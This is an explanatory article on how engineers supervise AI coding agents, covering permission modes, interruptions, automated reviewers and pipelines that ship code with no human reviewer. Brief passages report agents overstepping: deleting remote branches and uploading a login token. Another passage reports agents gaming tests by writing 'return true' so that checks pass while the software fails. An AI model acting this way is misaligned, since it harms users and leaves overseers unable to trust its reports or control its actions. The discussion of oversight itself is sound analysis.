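# How engineers supervise AI coding agents, from checking every line to stepping in when the agent is stuck

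## Coding agents and the points where a person can check them

A coding agent is an AI model that works on software in a loop, reading files, editing code and running commands until it finishes the task or stops. An engineer describes the change in ordinary language, and the agent writes the code. Well-known examples are Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

In line-by-line supervision, an engineer approves each action before the coding agent takes it, reads every changed line before accepting the work, or does both. In supervision by intervention, the engineer lets the agent run and steps in when it asks a question, stalls or goes the wrong way. Many engineers have moved from line-by-line supervision to intervention since agents came into wide use in 2025, and they disagree about whether that is wise. Much of the disagreement depends on what a person can see at each stage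 of the agent's work.

### The agent loop

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, defines a coding agent as a large language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a given goal. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, only produces text, so it cannot open a file itself. An ordinary program around the model, which engineers call the harness, does that for it.

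The harness first sends the model the task description. The model's reply may contain a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for one action, such as editing a file or running a command. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the record of the exchange and sends the whole record back to the model, which replies again. Before a sensitive action, the harness can pause and show a permission prompt, which asks the person to approve the action.

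The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in OpenAI's agent. A turn runs from a person's instruction to the agent's next stop. It can include hundreds of tool calls and always ends with a message to the person, usually a report of what the agent did and sometimes a question. Several turns make up a session.

The record grows with every tool call, and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness replaces a record that gets too long with a summary. According to *How Claude Code works*, a page in Anthropic's manual for the product, the summary may omit detailed instructions from early in the session. An engineer who starts by telling the agent to leave the payment code alone can't be sure that the agent will still have that instruction hours later.

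Suppose an online shop's monthly sales report leaves out every order from the last day of the month, and an engineer asks an agent to fix it. The agent would run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again, much like the example in the Claude Code manual. Tests are small programs that run parts of the software and compare the result with the right answer. If no test covers the last day of the month, the agent may write one.

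When the agent stops, it leaves a diff, a list of the lines it added to or removed from the code. An engineer, or in some cases the agent itself, then submits the change as a pull request, which is a request to merge it into the team's shared code. In a code review, a person other than the author reads the change before the team merges it. Some teams also use an automated reviewer, an AI model that reads proposed changes and reports defects before the merge. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one that the company runs on changes to its own code.

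### From autocomplete to hours of work

Early AI coding tools completed the line or block that an engineer was typing. Chatbots came next. Anthropic says that between 2023 and 2025 its staff used them to generate short snippets, which they copied into their text editors. With either tool, code entered the project only when a person accepted it or pasted it in. Coding agents write into the files directly and run what they have written, so a person no longer has to handle each piece. Anthropic now describes agents that take on hours of work and pass parts of it to other agents.

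METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task AI models can manage. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that this figure doubles about every 3.6 months. A model with a 27-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, so an engineer who hands over a task of that length should expect about half of attempts to fail. The agent itself does not necessarily run for 27 hours.

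Actual turns are much shorter. In a passage reproduced on the website Ftrain, Anthropic compared an earlier METR figure of nearly five hours with usage of Claude Code. Only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic pointed out that METR tests models without human interaction, whereas in real use the agent pauses for feedback and people interrupt it.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR rates a task by how long human testers took to finish it, and those times are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included that uncertainty in METR's analysis and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

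It is also unclear how well test tasks match ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates built on METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. METR itself found models weaker on tasks where success can't be checked automatically. When it had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The 27-hour figure therefore describes work that can largely be checked with a test. Much everyday software work has no such test, so a person has to check it.

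### Four places to check

A person can check an agent's work at four points: the plan, each action, the work in progress and the finished diff.

An engineer can check the agent's plan before any code exists. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and proposes what to do without editing the source files. At this stage, the engineer can correct a misunderstanding with one sentence. But a plan is prose, and an engineer who agrees to "correct the date range in the sales report" may know very little about how the agent will do it.

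Permission prompts let a person check each action before the agent takes it. Claude Code's manual mode asks before file edits and shell commands (instructions to the computer's operating system). A looser mode allows edits but still asks about most commands. Under auto-approve, the agent acts without asking permission for each action. Auto mode is a middle option in which an AI classifier checks actions in the person's place and blocks the risky ones. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several subscription plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Newer versions start in it more widely, so an engineer who wants to approve every action now has to choose to. They can do this easily with a keyboard shortcut that changes modes mid-session (Anthropic, *Permission modes*).

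While the agent works, the engineer can interrupt it. In Claude Code, pressing Esc cancels the running tool call. The engineer can also type a correction without stopping the agent, which reads it once the current tool calls finish. Engineers have to be watching the agent to step in this way, and often they aren't. Robbes and colleagues describe agents that work in the background while developers do other things and check on them between tasks.

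The engineer can also wait and check the finished diff. In Anthropic's user guide *Loop engineering*, the agent hands back something it "believes works", and the person then checks it. The engineer can read the changed lines, try out the program, or do both. A diff is much quicker to read than the session because it contains only the net change, but it is also less informative, since twenty minutes of failed attempts may leave no trace in it.

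### Approving actions and reading code

Line-by-line supervision covers two habits, approving the agent's actions and reading its code, and an engineer can drop one and keep the other. An engineer who turns on auto-approve may still read every changed line before the merge, while another may click through every permission prompt and then merge the diff unread. The habits overlap in manual mode, where a prompt for a file edit shows the proposed lines, so the engineer reads the code in pieces.

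Approval protects whatever the agent can reach while it runs, including servers and databases that other people depend on, and reading the diff protects the software that the team will ship. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from the company's internal log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are lines of development on a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. Neither action necessarily changed the project's code, so an engineer could have read the diff carefully and found nothing. Approval can also miss mistakes in the code, because a person who asks only whether an action is dangerous will let through a safe edit that gets a calculation wrong.

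Auto mode is designed around this difference. Edits to files inside the project skip the classifier because the engineer can review them later through version control, the system that records every change to the code. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, unless a standing rule already allows them. Auto mode thus replaces the engineer's approval of actions but still leaves the engineer to read the code, which they may or may not do.

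So evidence about one habit is not enough to judge the other. People who approve almost every prompt may still read their diffs closely, and engineers on a team that merges unread pull requests may still refuse dangerous commands.

### When an agent is stuck

Engineers who supervise an agent by intervening need to know when to step in. The usual rule is to do so when the agent is "stuck", which can mean several quite different situations.

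The simplest point for a person to step in is when the agent lacks some information, asks a question and waits for a reply. An agent can also get stuck on an error, editing the code repeatedly while the same test keeps failing. Software can detect some of the cases where an agent is stuck. Anthropic explains that in auto mode, the harness stops the model and calls in the person after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in one session.

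An agent may also do the wrong thing without asking a question or hitting an error. For example, it may rebuild a whole page when the engineer wanted one label changed. To catch this, the engineer has to watch at least some of the work and know enough about the software to recognise that the agent is going in the wrong direction.

An agent can also fail silently, producing wrong work that looks finished. The user sees no error or question, because the model's own output determines when the task counts as complete. Bolin describes how a turn in Codex ends with a message and control returns to the user. That message can read the same after a mistaken fix as after a correct one, so an engineer who waits for the agent to get stuck gets no signal to step in.

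### The sales report under three regimes

Suppose the shop's orders are missing because a shared function, `month_end`, returns midnight at the start of the month's last day, and the sales report counts orders only up to that moment. The agent fixes the report by making the function return midnight at the end of that day. But the subscription code uses the same function to decide when to charge customers, so March's charge moves from 31 March to 1 April. No test covers the charge date. To check its repair, the agent also runs a command that rebuilds all the stored reports in the live database, which overwrites corrections the shop's accountant had made by hand.

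If the engineer approves every action, she has to stay at her desk to answer a series of permission prompts: run the tests, add a new test, edit the date function, run the tests again, rebuild the reports. She has a chance to stop both mistakes before they happen. The last prompt shows the command, and she can refuse it if she realises that it writes to the live database. The prompt for the edit shows the changed line, but that line doesn't mention subscriptions, and she is reading it to decide whether the agent may continue.

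If she reads only the diff, she turns on auto-approve and comes back later to a message and two changed files. One holds the new test, and the other is the file of shared date functions, with one line altered. She can now consider the change as a whole, and because the file is shared, she should wonder what else calls `month_end`. She does a quick search, finds the subscription code, and sends the work back. The diff doesn't show the rebuild command. She could find it in Claude Code's log of tool calls if she had a reason to look. By then the accountant's corrections are gone, and Claude Code's undo feature can't bring them back because it restores files, not databases.

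If she steps in only when needed, she gives the agent the task and turns to other work. The agent stops to ask whether a day begins at midnight in the shop's time zone or the customer's, and she answers. Ten minutes later she glances at the screen, sees the agent redesigning the report's layout, presses Esc and tells it to leave the layout alone. The agent later tells her that the report includes the last day's orders and that all tests pass. She opens the report, sees orders from 31 March and accepts the work without reading the date function. In auto mode the classifier might have blocked the rebuild command, but plain auto-approve lets it run. An automated reviewer, or a colleague who reads the pull request, may still catch the change to `month_end` before the merge. If neither does, the shop charges its subscribers a day late until somebody notices.

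## How engineers changed the way they work

### What Anthropic's engineers delegated in 2025

In August 2025, engineers and researchers at Anthropic said they used the company's Claude models in 59% of their daily work on average, up from 28% a year earlier, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. These figures come from a survey of 132 staff in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), which also drew on interviews with 53 of them and 200,000 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that staff ran in February and August.

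Some respondents may have taken "fully delegate" to mean handing over work that needs no checking, and others work that needs only a quick look. Under either definition, a typical respondent was supervising about two-thirds or more of the work they gave Claude.

Engineers decided which tasks to give Claude largely by how hard the result would be to check. One said Claude was good for "everything where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". They also handed over self-contained pieces of a project, throwaway code, boring jobs, and simple work in areas they didn't know well. One engineer didn't use Claude for anything that would take less than ten minutes. Another often found it quicker to do a task alone than to explain to Claude everything they knew about how their team's code worked.

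Most interviewees kept the high-level thinking and the design decisions that depended on taste or on knowing the organisation. Claude Code users in general divide the work similarly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, found that people make most of the decisions about what to do and Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. But staff were already using Claude for more design work in 2025, when code design and planning rose from 1.0% of their transcripts in February to 9.9% in August.

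Engineers came to trust coding agents gradually. One engineer compared it to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes, then for routes where only the last mile was unfamiliar, and finally for the daily commute. This engineer first asked Claude for code in SQL, a database language they didn't know, while still writing their own Python. But a coding mistake can go unnoticed for longer than a wrong route, which a driver discovers on arrival. The shop's engineer might not learn about the subscription dates until customers complain.

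The transcripts show the same shift without relying on anyone's memory. Claude Code's longest unbroken run of tool calls in a session averaged 9.8 in February and 21.2 in August. Over the same months, the number of times a person gave input fell from 6.2 to 4.1 per transcript. The tasks also became harder, rising from 3.2 to 3.8 on Anthropic's five-point scale. A typical task at the lower score was fixing a Python import error, and one at the higher score was building a caching system, which stores results so a program can reuse them.

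So the staff gave fewer instructions for harder work. This doesn't show how many of them stopped reading the code, because an engineer can send four messages instead of six and still read every changed line at the end.

The survey has several weaknesses, most of which Anthropic lists itself. Anthropic got 68 responses from posts in internal Slack channels and 64 from direct messages to 207 people, and it interviewed the first 53 who agreed. People with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to answer. The responses weren't anonymous, and the respondents worked for the company that makes Claude. Their estimate that Claude made them 50% more productive deserves particular caution, since developers in a controlled experiment misjudged their own speed. The transcripts avoid these problems, but the way Anthropic sampled them shows only changes in the mix of work, not in its volume.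 A larger share of planning sessions therefore doesn't necessarily mean that less planning happened elsewhere.

### What researchers saw when they watched developers

Two studies from 2025 don't depend on Anthropic's staff or logs. In one, *Why AI Agents Still Need You*, researchers watched 19 developers use Cursor on 33 issues (bug reports or feature requests). The developers chose their first issue freely, thought aloud as they worked, and tried to use the agent for everything except small manual edits. Before moving to another issue, they had to say they were completely happy with the change and would put their name to it.

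Some developers gave the agent a whole issue at once, while others split it into smaller tasks. Those who handed over the whole issue were less successful, according to Robbes and colleagues' summary of the results. The main obstacle was that the agent lacked project-specific knowledge, much of which the developers knew but nobody had written down. When developers supplied it, the agent did better. The Anthropic engineer who found it quicker to work alone had run into the same problem.

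This is some evidence against handing over a whole task and waiting, at least with the agents of early 2025. But the developers chose their own approach, so those who split up their issues may have been more skilled or had different issues. The instructions also pushed everyone to use the agent more than they might have otherwise.

The second study, *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), found that when experienced developers built new features, they wrote a plan or corrected one that the AI had drafted, and then reviewed the output. The title contrasts this with "vibe coding", a term that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined for programming in which people "forget that the code even exists". Nine of the 13 developers whom the researchers observed carefully reviewed every change. In an earlier experiment by Becker and colleagues, 75% of open-source developers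 said they read every line of AI-generated code.

The title makes the result sound more uniform than it was. Four of the 13 did not carefully review every change even with a researcher watching, though being watched probably makes people more careful than usual. With a sample this small, the true share among professionals could be much higher or lower than nine in 13. Still, the study fits Anthropic's survey. In 2025, most experienced engineers who used agents were still checking the work closely.

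### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied Claude Code users in general, not just the company's own staff, from late 2025 to early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

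The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, which had hardly changed in months. Only the longest turns changed much. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that the new users and a return to ordinary work after the holidays may explain the drop.

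The lengthening therefore applies to a tiny fraction of turns, and the typical user does not leave an agent alone for an hour. But a change among experienced users may not show up in an average that includes many newcomers. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier series, in which people gave input 4.1 times per transcript in August, because the two studies evidently counted different things.

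Anthropic also examined tool calls made through its API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. It found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% for highly complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving every step takes more of a person's time. They may also come disproportionately from experienced users. Claude classified the calls and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the real shares are probably lower.

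To find out why work stopped, Anthropic had Claude group the reasons in 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The most common reasons on each side were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To give missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
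| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People therefore often stepped in at the agent's request. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as plan mode may affect the number of stops.

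An engineer can answer most of these questions without reading any code. In the shop's case, the agent asked whose time zone to use, and the engineer answered correctly, but the answer was irrelevant to whether the edit to `month_end` was safe.

### Whether the interruptions show active monitoring

People approve fewer actions yet interrupt more often, perhaps because auto-approve changes how they object. In manual mode, the shop's engineer can refuse a command she dislikes at the prompt. Under auto-approve, she has to press Esc while the agent is working, which counts as an interruption. She may therefore interrupt more even if she objects exactly as often as before.

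Anthropic similarly interprets the pattern as a change in how people supervise. It also argues that the rise in interruptions "indicates some form of active monitoring" by experienced users. That may be true of many of them, but the figures are also consistent with other explanations.

A rough calculation suggests that the switch to auto-approve was probably not the only change that raised the overall interruption rate from 5% to 9%. Suppose that people interrupt auto-approved turns at one fixed rate and manually approved turns at another, regardless of experience, and that the share of auto-approved turns rises from 20% to 40%, like the share of sessions. To produce the whole increase, people would have to interrupt 21% of auto-approved turns and only 1% of the others. Such a large gap is possible but not very likely.

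Experienced users may interrupt more often because they pay closer attention. Anthropic mentions another possible explanation in a footnote: they take on harder tasks, which need more human input. If their turns also last longer, they have more time to interrupt each one. The study counts interruptions per turn, so someone who interrupts twice as often per turn, but whose turns last twice as long, isn't stepping in any more often per minute of work.

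The experienced users may also have been different from the start. The data on experience covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so a user had to run about five or more sessions a day to reach 750. People who use an agent that heavily may have been comfortable with auto-approve from their first week, while more cautious users may never have reached 750 sessions. Claude Code also asked for approval at the time unless the user changed the setting, so some of the rise may reflect people discovering the option. Now that auto mode is the default on several plans, a low rate of manual approval is even weaker evidence of how much someone trusts the agent.

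The reasons for interrupting are more informative than the rate. About a third of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction, and these are the best evidence that someone was following the work. Another 17% came from people who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive, but a person can notice a frozen screen without understanding the code. People who stopped Claude because they had enough help or wanted to take over may not have seen anything wrong. Anthropic doesn't break these reasons down by experience, so it isn't clear whether corrections account for the rise in interruptions.

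Even a screen recording may not show how closely a developer is watching an agent. For *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), researchers recorded ten developers using GitHub Copilot, another coding agent, in March 2026. They warn that the time a developer appears to spend monitoring the agent may overstate their attention, because a person can leave a window open and look elsewhere. It can also understate their attention, since people may read code without touching the mouse. Usage logs are even weaker evidence because they contain less than a screen recording.

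Other log studies, including two described in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), also find developers who keep correcting their agents. Tang and colleagues analysed 11,579 sessions with Cursor and GitHub Copilot and found that developers rarely specified a task fully at the start. They refined their requests as they went and actively managed the agent, but they also left the agent some of the work of understanding and checking the code. Baumann and colleagues studied 6,000 sessions with command-line agents and found that only 44% of the code the agents wrote ended up in final commits, the saved versions of the project. Developers may have rejected some of the missing code, and the agents may have replaced some as they worked.

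Experienced users clearly still supervise their agents. To measure how well they do it, someone would need to know how many turns went wrong without an interruption, which a count of interruptions leaves out.

### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concluded from its February study that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". If that is right, many engineers are supervising agents more closely than they need to.

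The longest turns lengthened smoothly, which is one argument for the overhang. If the models' abilities alone had limited turn length, it should have jumped with each new model. The gradual growth suggests that people were slowly learning to use abilities the models already had. Anthropic acknowledges that steady improvements to Claude Code could also explain the growth, and the dip after mid-January suggests that changes in who uses the product can affect turn length too.

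Anthropic's second argument is that Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell. Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. The staff also got better models in those months, so the result shows that they could safely intervene less as the models improved, but not that they had been holding the earlier models back.

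The gap between Claude Code's longest turns and METR's time horizons is the weakest part of the case. Kinniment and colleagues now estimate a horizon of 27 hours, which makes the gap look far wider than it did in February. But METR counts human working time, and an agent may finish the same task much faster. The estimate is also for a 50% success rate, and few engineers would want to leave an agent alone at that rate.

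Evidence from real work at OpenAI suggests a smaller overhang. *Research acceleration* (2026) used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes of OpenAI researchers' tasks. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Some of those interventions may have been unnecessary, but if a fair share were needed, the agents succeeded partly because people helped them.

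*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports newer figures from OpenAI. By November, agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. An engineer may therefore be able to leave an agent alone with one kind of task but need to watch it closely on another, even if both would take a person the same time.

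### Running several agents at once

Some engineers at Anthropic were already running several copies of Claude at once in 2025. One researcher had the copies try different approaches to the same problem. Another employee estimated that at least 70% of their work had shifted from writing new code to reviewing and revising it.

In February 2026, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman described a sharper change. He said some of the company's best engineers had basically stopped writing code themselves since December, according to a retelling in gu-log's *Inside OpenAI* (2026). His account covers only about two months and an unstated number of engineers, and OpenAI sells the agent they were using. Simon Willison, an engineer and blogger who doesn't work for OpenAI, wrote in September that 2026 was the year agentic engineering took off at OpenAI, as it had for "pretty much everyone else" (Willison, 2026).

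Giving one agent more freedom and running more agents are separate steps. For this reason, Osmani argues in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the features of today's coding agents don't fit on a single scale. An engineer can run four agents and approve each one's plan, or run a single agent all night without checking on it. But each extra agent leaves the engineer less time to watch the others.

OpenAI reports that until June 2026, its agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays, or nearly 25 hours, for every workday of human labour. Some of that time may have been at night, and the total may include subagents, which other agents start and direct. Even so, no one can follow 25 hours of work in an eight-hour day, so these researchers have to sample the work, wait for questions or check the results.

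The median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and Udinmwen reports that top researchers used up to $23,000. Most companies would not pay that much for one employee, so OpenAI's figures show how engineers work when cost hardly limits them.

Engineers who no longer write code may still direct the work closely. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The figure comes from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, and the news site Decrypt covered it in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. Steering could mean anything from one short correction to an afternoon of detailed instructions.

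Researchers have begun to study this supervision as work in its own right. For *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), researchers watched experienced developers do their own tasks with their usual agents and asked them to draw diagrams of how they supervised. The study draws on an older theory about how people oversee automated machines. Each session centered on a 40-minute task, long enough to see how someone handles ordinary turns but too short for the longest ones.

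*Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes one of those long runs. The three work at Google and wrote the account for the model's launch, so they had reason to choose a run that went well. They left the agent alone for 11 hours to find and fix slow code in one of Google's open-source projects, which has nearly 17,000 unit tests. Human reviewers then accepted two of the proposed optimisations and rejected four. The two they accepted cut the time the software needs to prepare a long session by about 40% and sped up its first loading by 21%.

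## The case for letting agents run and stepping in when needed

Weale and colleagues let their agent work alone overnight, but people read its changes before accepting any. This is the moderate version of supervision by intervention, in which the agent acts without asking permission for each step and a person reads the final diff before the merge. In the strong version, nobody reads the diff, and the team accepts a change because it meets a written specification and passes tests and automated review. Both versions rest on largely the same argument, but more of its claims must be true to justify the strong version.

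### The argument

Supporters of intervention reason from four premises to a conclusion about what oversight is.

| Step in the argument | Can evidence settle it? |
|---|---|
| People have limited attention, and repeated approval dulls it. | Yes. Researchers can count how many harmful actions people approve as the prompts pile up. |
| An engineer can undo most of what a coding agent does. | Yes. Researchers can count the actions that nobody can reverse, and what those cost. |
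| Tests and the agent's own questions bring many errors to light. | Yes. Researchers can plant errors and count how many get through. |
| A person's time does more good on goals and plans than on single steps. | In part. Teams can compare the results, but they may value speed and understanding differently. |
| Therefore, oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. | In part. Whether people step in in time is factual, but how much control they ought to keep is a judgement. |

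In its February study of agent autonomy, Anthropic described effective oversight as "being in a position to intervene when it matters". It advised policymakers against requiring people to approve every action, because such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It suggested they focus instead on whether people can monitor an agent and step in effectively. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice, since a legal duty to approve every action would make Claude Code much slower to use.

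The advice also covers only the approval of actions. Anthropic notes that software suits this kind of supervision because people can test, compare and review the output before release. Its argument for dropping approvals therefore relies on a later check, and doesn't by itself support merging code that nobody has read.

### Limited attention

*Approval is not oversight* (2026), an opinion piece from the software vendor Unless, calls a permission prompt "a queue people learn to clear, not a control". The programmer lucasfcosta says that reviewing every small step is safer than letting an agent run unattended, but that someone who still has to steer each minor decision hasn't delegated much.

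If frequent prompts dull attention, however, the agent could ask less often. An engineer would probably read a prompt that appeared only before the agent touched a live database. Supporters mostly accept this, and auto mode works in a similar way, but the engineer never sees the risky actions its classifier wrongly allows. The useful comparison is therefore between a tired person and an imperfect classifier, which Anthropic has tested in a trial.

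Supporters of the strong version say that code review has the same problem. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that in one of the web-hosting company's largest codebases, people approved over half of pull requests without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. Voss cites a 2024 conference paper on five large projects, in which 64.7% of pull requests received no review comments.

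But a reviewer who reads a correct change carefully may have no comments. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) points out that review can also improve code before anyone opens the diff, because engineers keep to higher standards when they know that colleagues will examine their work. Counting comments misses that effect. A better test is to stop requiring the review and see what goes wrong, as Vercel and Meta have both done for some changes.

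### Undoing mistakes

Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls made through its API, about half of them for software work. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

A small share of tool calls can still affect a large share of turns. Only 0.8% of the calls in Anthropic's sample were irreversible, but an agent that made 100 calls drawn at random from that sample would have about a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action. The chance is probably lower for coding, because agents spend much of their time reading and editing files. Still, the low rate per call is little reassurance for an engineer who leaves an agent running all day.

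Some mistakes are also easy to fix in the code but have effects that are harder to undo. The shop's engineer can restore the old `month_end` function in a minute, but by the time someone notices the problem, the shop may have charged hundreds of customers on the wrong day.

Supporters reply that a team can make more of its agents' actions reversible by running each agent in an isolated copy of the system, limiting its access to what the task needs, and shipping changes in small pieces. *AI is approving our pull requests*, from the customer-service software company Intercom, reports that merged code is running within 12 minutes on average, so engineers can find and roll back a bad change while they still remember it. Intercom says downtime from breaking changes fell by 35% during a push to double productivity. But its AI approved only about a fifth of pull requests without a human reviewer,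 so the fall is weak evidence about the safety of code that no human has reviewed.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that fixes many problems after the merge because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Lopopolo adds that this would be irresponsible for a team that produced changes more slowly. The team was building an internal beta with hundreds of users at OpenAI and some outside testers, so it had more room for error than a shop that charges people's cards.

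### Tests and questions

lucasfcosta wants automated checks to send bad work back to the agent before a person has to look at it. The agent first writes a short plan, and a second agent reviews the approach. After each edit, the agent runs the tests and gets an automated review. Near the end, it starts the application and tries the new feature in a real browser. lucasfcosta found the automated reviewers the most effective of these checks, but still reads the result at the end. This is the moderate version, with much of the routine checking done before the person arrives.

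Agents can also cheat on tests. When the security company StrongDM asked agents to write all of its AI team's code, they took shortcuts such as `return true`, McCarthy (2026) recalls in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. This line makes a function report success whatever it receives, so a narrow test passes even though the software doesn't work.

An agent can also do damage without cheating. Osmani's *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates* (2026) gives the example of an agent that adds a login option, finds that the page has room for only three, and removes one that customers were using. Letting the agent ask questions doesn't prevent this, because it asks only about what it recognises as uncertain.

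The usual remedy is to put the checks where the agent can't change them. navan.dev's *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), by a member of StrongDM's team, also asks for proof that a bug occurred before the change and stopped after it. This rules out tests that would have passed without the change, but it doesn't catch faults that nobody thought to test for, like the shop's late subscription charges.

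### Time for goals and plans

Osmani (2026) says in *Software Factories, Light and Dark* that an hour spent on design can save a long code review. The engineer corrects a bad decision in a 200-line plan instead of searching for it in 2,000 lines of generated code.

Kabuika goes further in *Let the Agent Merge*, arguing that agents should approve and merge their own work once they have shown that it fits the plan. Kabuika thinks unclear intentions are now a bigger danger than badly written code. Engineers used to check their assumptions with the people who had asked for a feature, but agents often build on theirs without asking. Kabuika would use this approach even for billing, dividing the work into versions small enough to define completely, including what must not change and what happens to existing customers.

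The shop's bug shows how hard that is. A careful specification for the sales report could list every figure in the report and never mention subscriptions, because the person writing it doesn't know that the report and subscriptions both use `month_end`. Kabuika suggests asking AI, before work starts, what hidden assumptions the code contains. That might well find the subscription code, but the protection would then come from reading the code, even if an AI model does it.

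People who read only plans may also lose track of how their software works. Osmani merged a feature for marking favourite films once its tests passed and it seemed fine in the browser. A couple of days later, Osmani wanted to adjust it but couldn't explain how it worked, and had to go through it step by step.

jbohnslav thinks reviewers should generally check requirements and results instead of lines, but sees this as a reason to make exceptions. Someone on the team needs a mental model of the code, and people should still read the parts where small changes have large effects. In jbohnslav's case, that is the code that splits the training of an AI model across several processors.

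### How a change ships without a human reader

StrongDM's AI team has two rules: people must not write code, and people must not review it. Its members call the result a software factory. Others call this kind of pipeline a "dark factory", after plants where robots work with the lights off. McCarthy and navan.dev together describe how such a pipeline handles a change:

1. A person or an automatic trigger supplies a task with a stated goal, limits on what the agent may change, and the evidence it must produce. For the shop, the goal would be a report that includes orders from 31 March.
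2. The agent tries to reproduce the bug. If it can't, it stops without changing anything. navan.dev considers this option essential, because an agent told to fix a bug may otherwise invent one.
3. The agent plans and makes the smallest change that should work, then runs the required checks. If they fail, it revises the change once or twice.
4. The pipeline runs the software through scenarios, which are complete stories of a user trying to do something. The team often keeps these outside the codebase, so the agent can't fit its code to them. Where the software depends on services such as Slack, the scenarios use imitations that agents have built.
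5. An AI model judges whether each run would satisfy the user. Failures go back to the agent, and the loop continues until the scenarios "pass (and stay passing)", in the words of StrongDM's *The Principles*.
6. The job ends with a change and its evidence, a decision to change nothing, a question for a person, or a retry because the tools failed.

The shop's bug would get through unless one of the scenarios followed a subscriber to the end of the month. Even then, the team could miss it, depending on how they score the runs. McCarthy uses a measure called satisfaction, the fraction of all runs that probably satisfy the user. Suppose the shop has 50 scenarios and runs each one 20 times. If the subscription scenario fails every time and the others always pass, satisfaction is still 98%. A team that accepts changes based on the overall score could ship a fault that affects every subscriber.

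Willison (2026) visited StrongDM's AI team in October 2025. *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* asks how anyone can show that software works when agents write both the code and its tests. Willison compares the hidden scenarios to an outside testing team, which is expensive but effective. StrongDM's pipeline is also expensive. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI models, which Willison puts at $20,000 a month. McCarthy reports no defect or incident rates, so it isn't clear how good the software is.

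Lopopolo's team relies more on automated reviewers. An agent reviews its own change, has other agents review it, and revises it until they all approve it. It can also record one video of the bug and another of the fix. People may review pull requests but don't have to, and agents often merge their own. In five months, the team merged about 1,500 pull requests and produced about a million lines of code.

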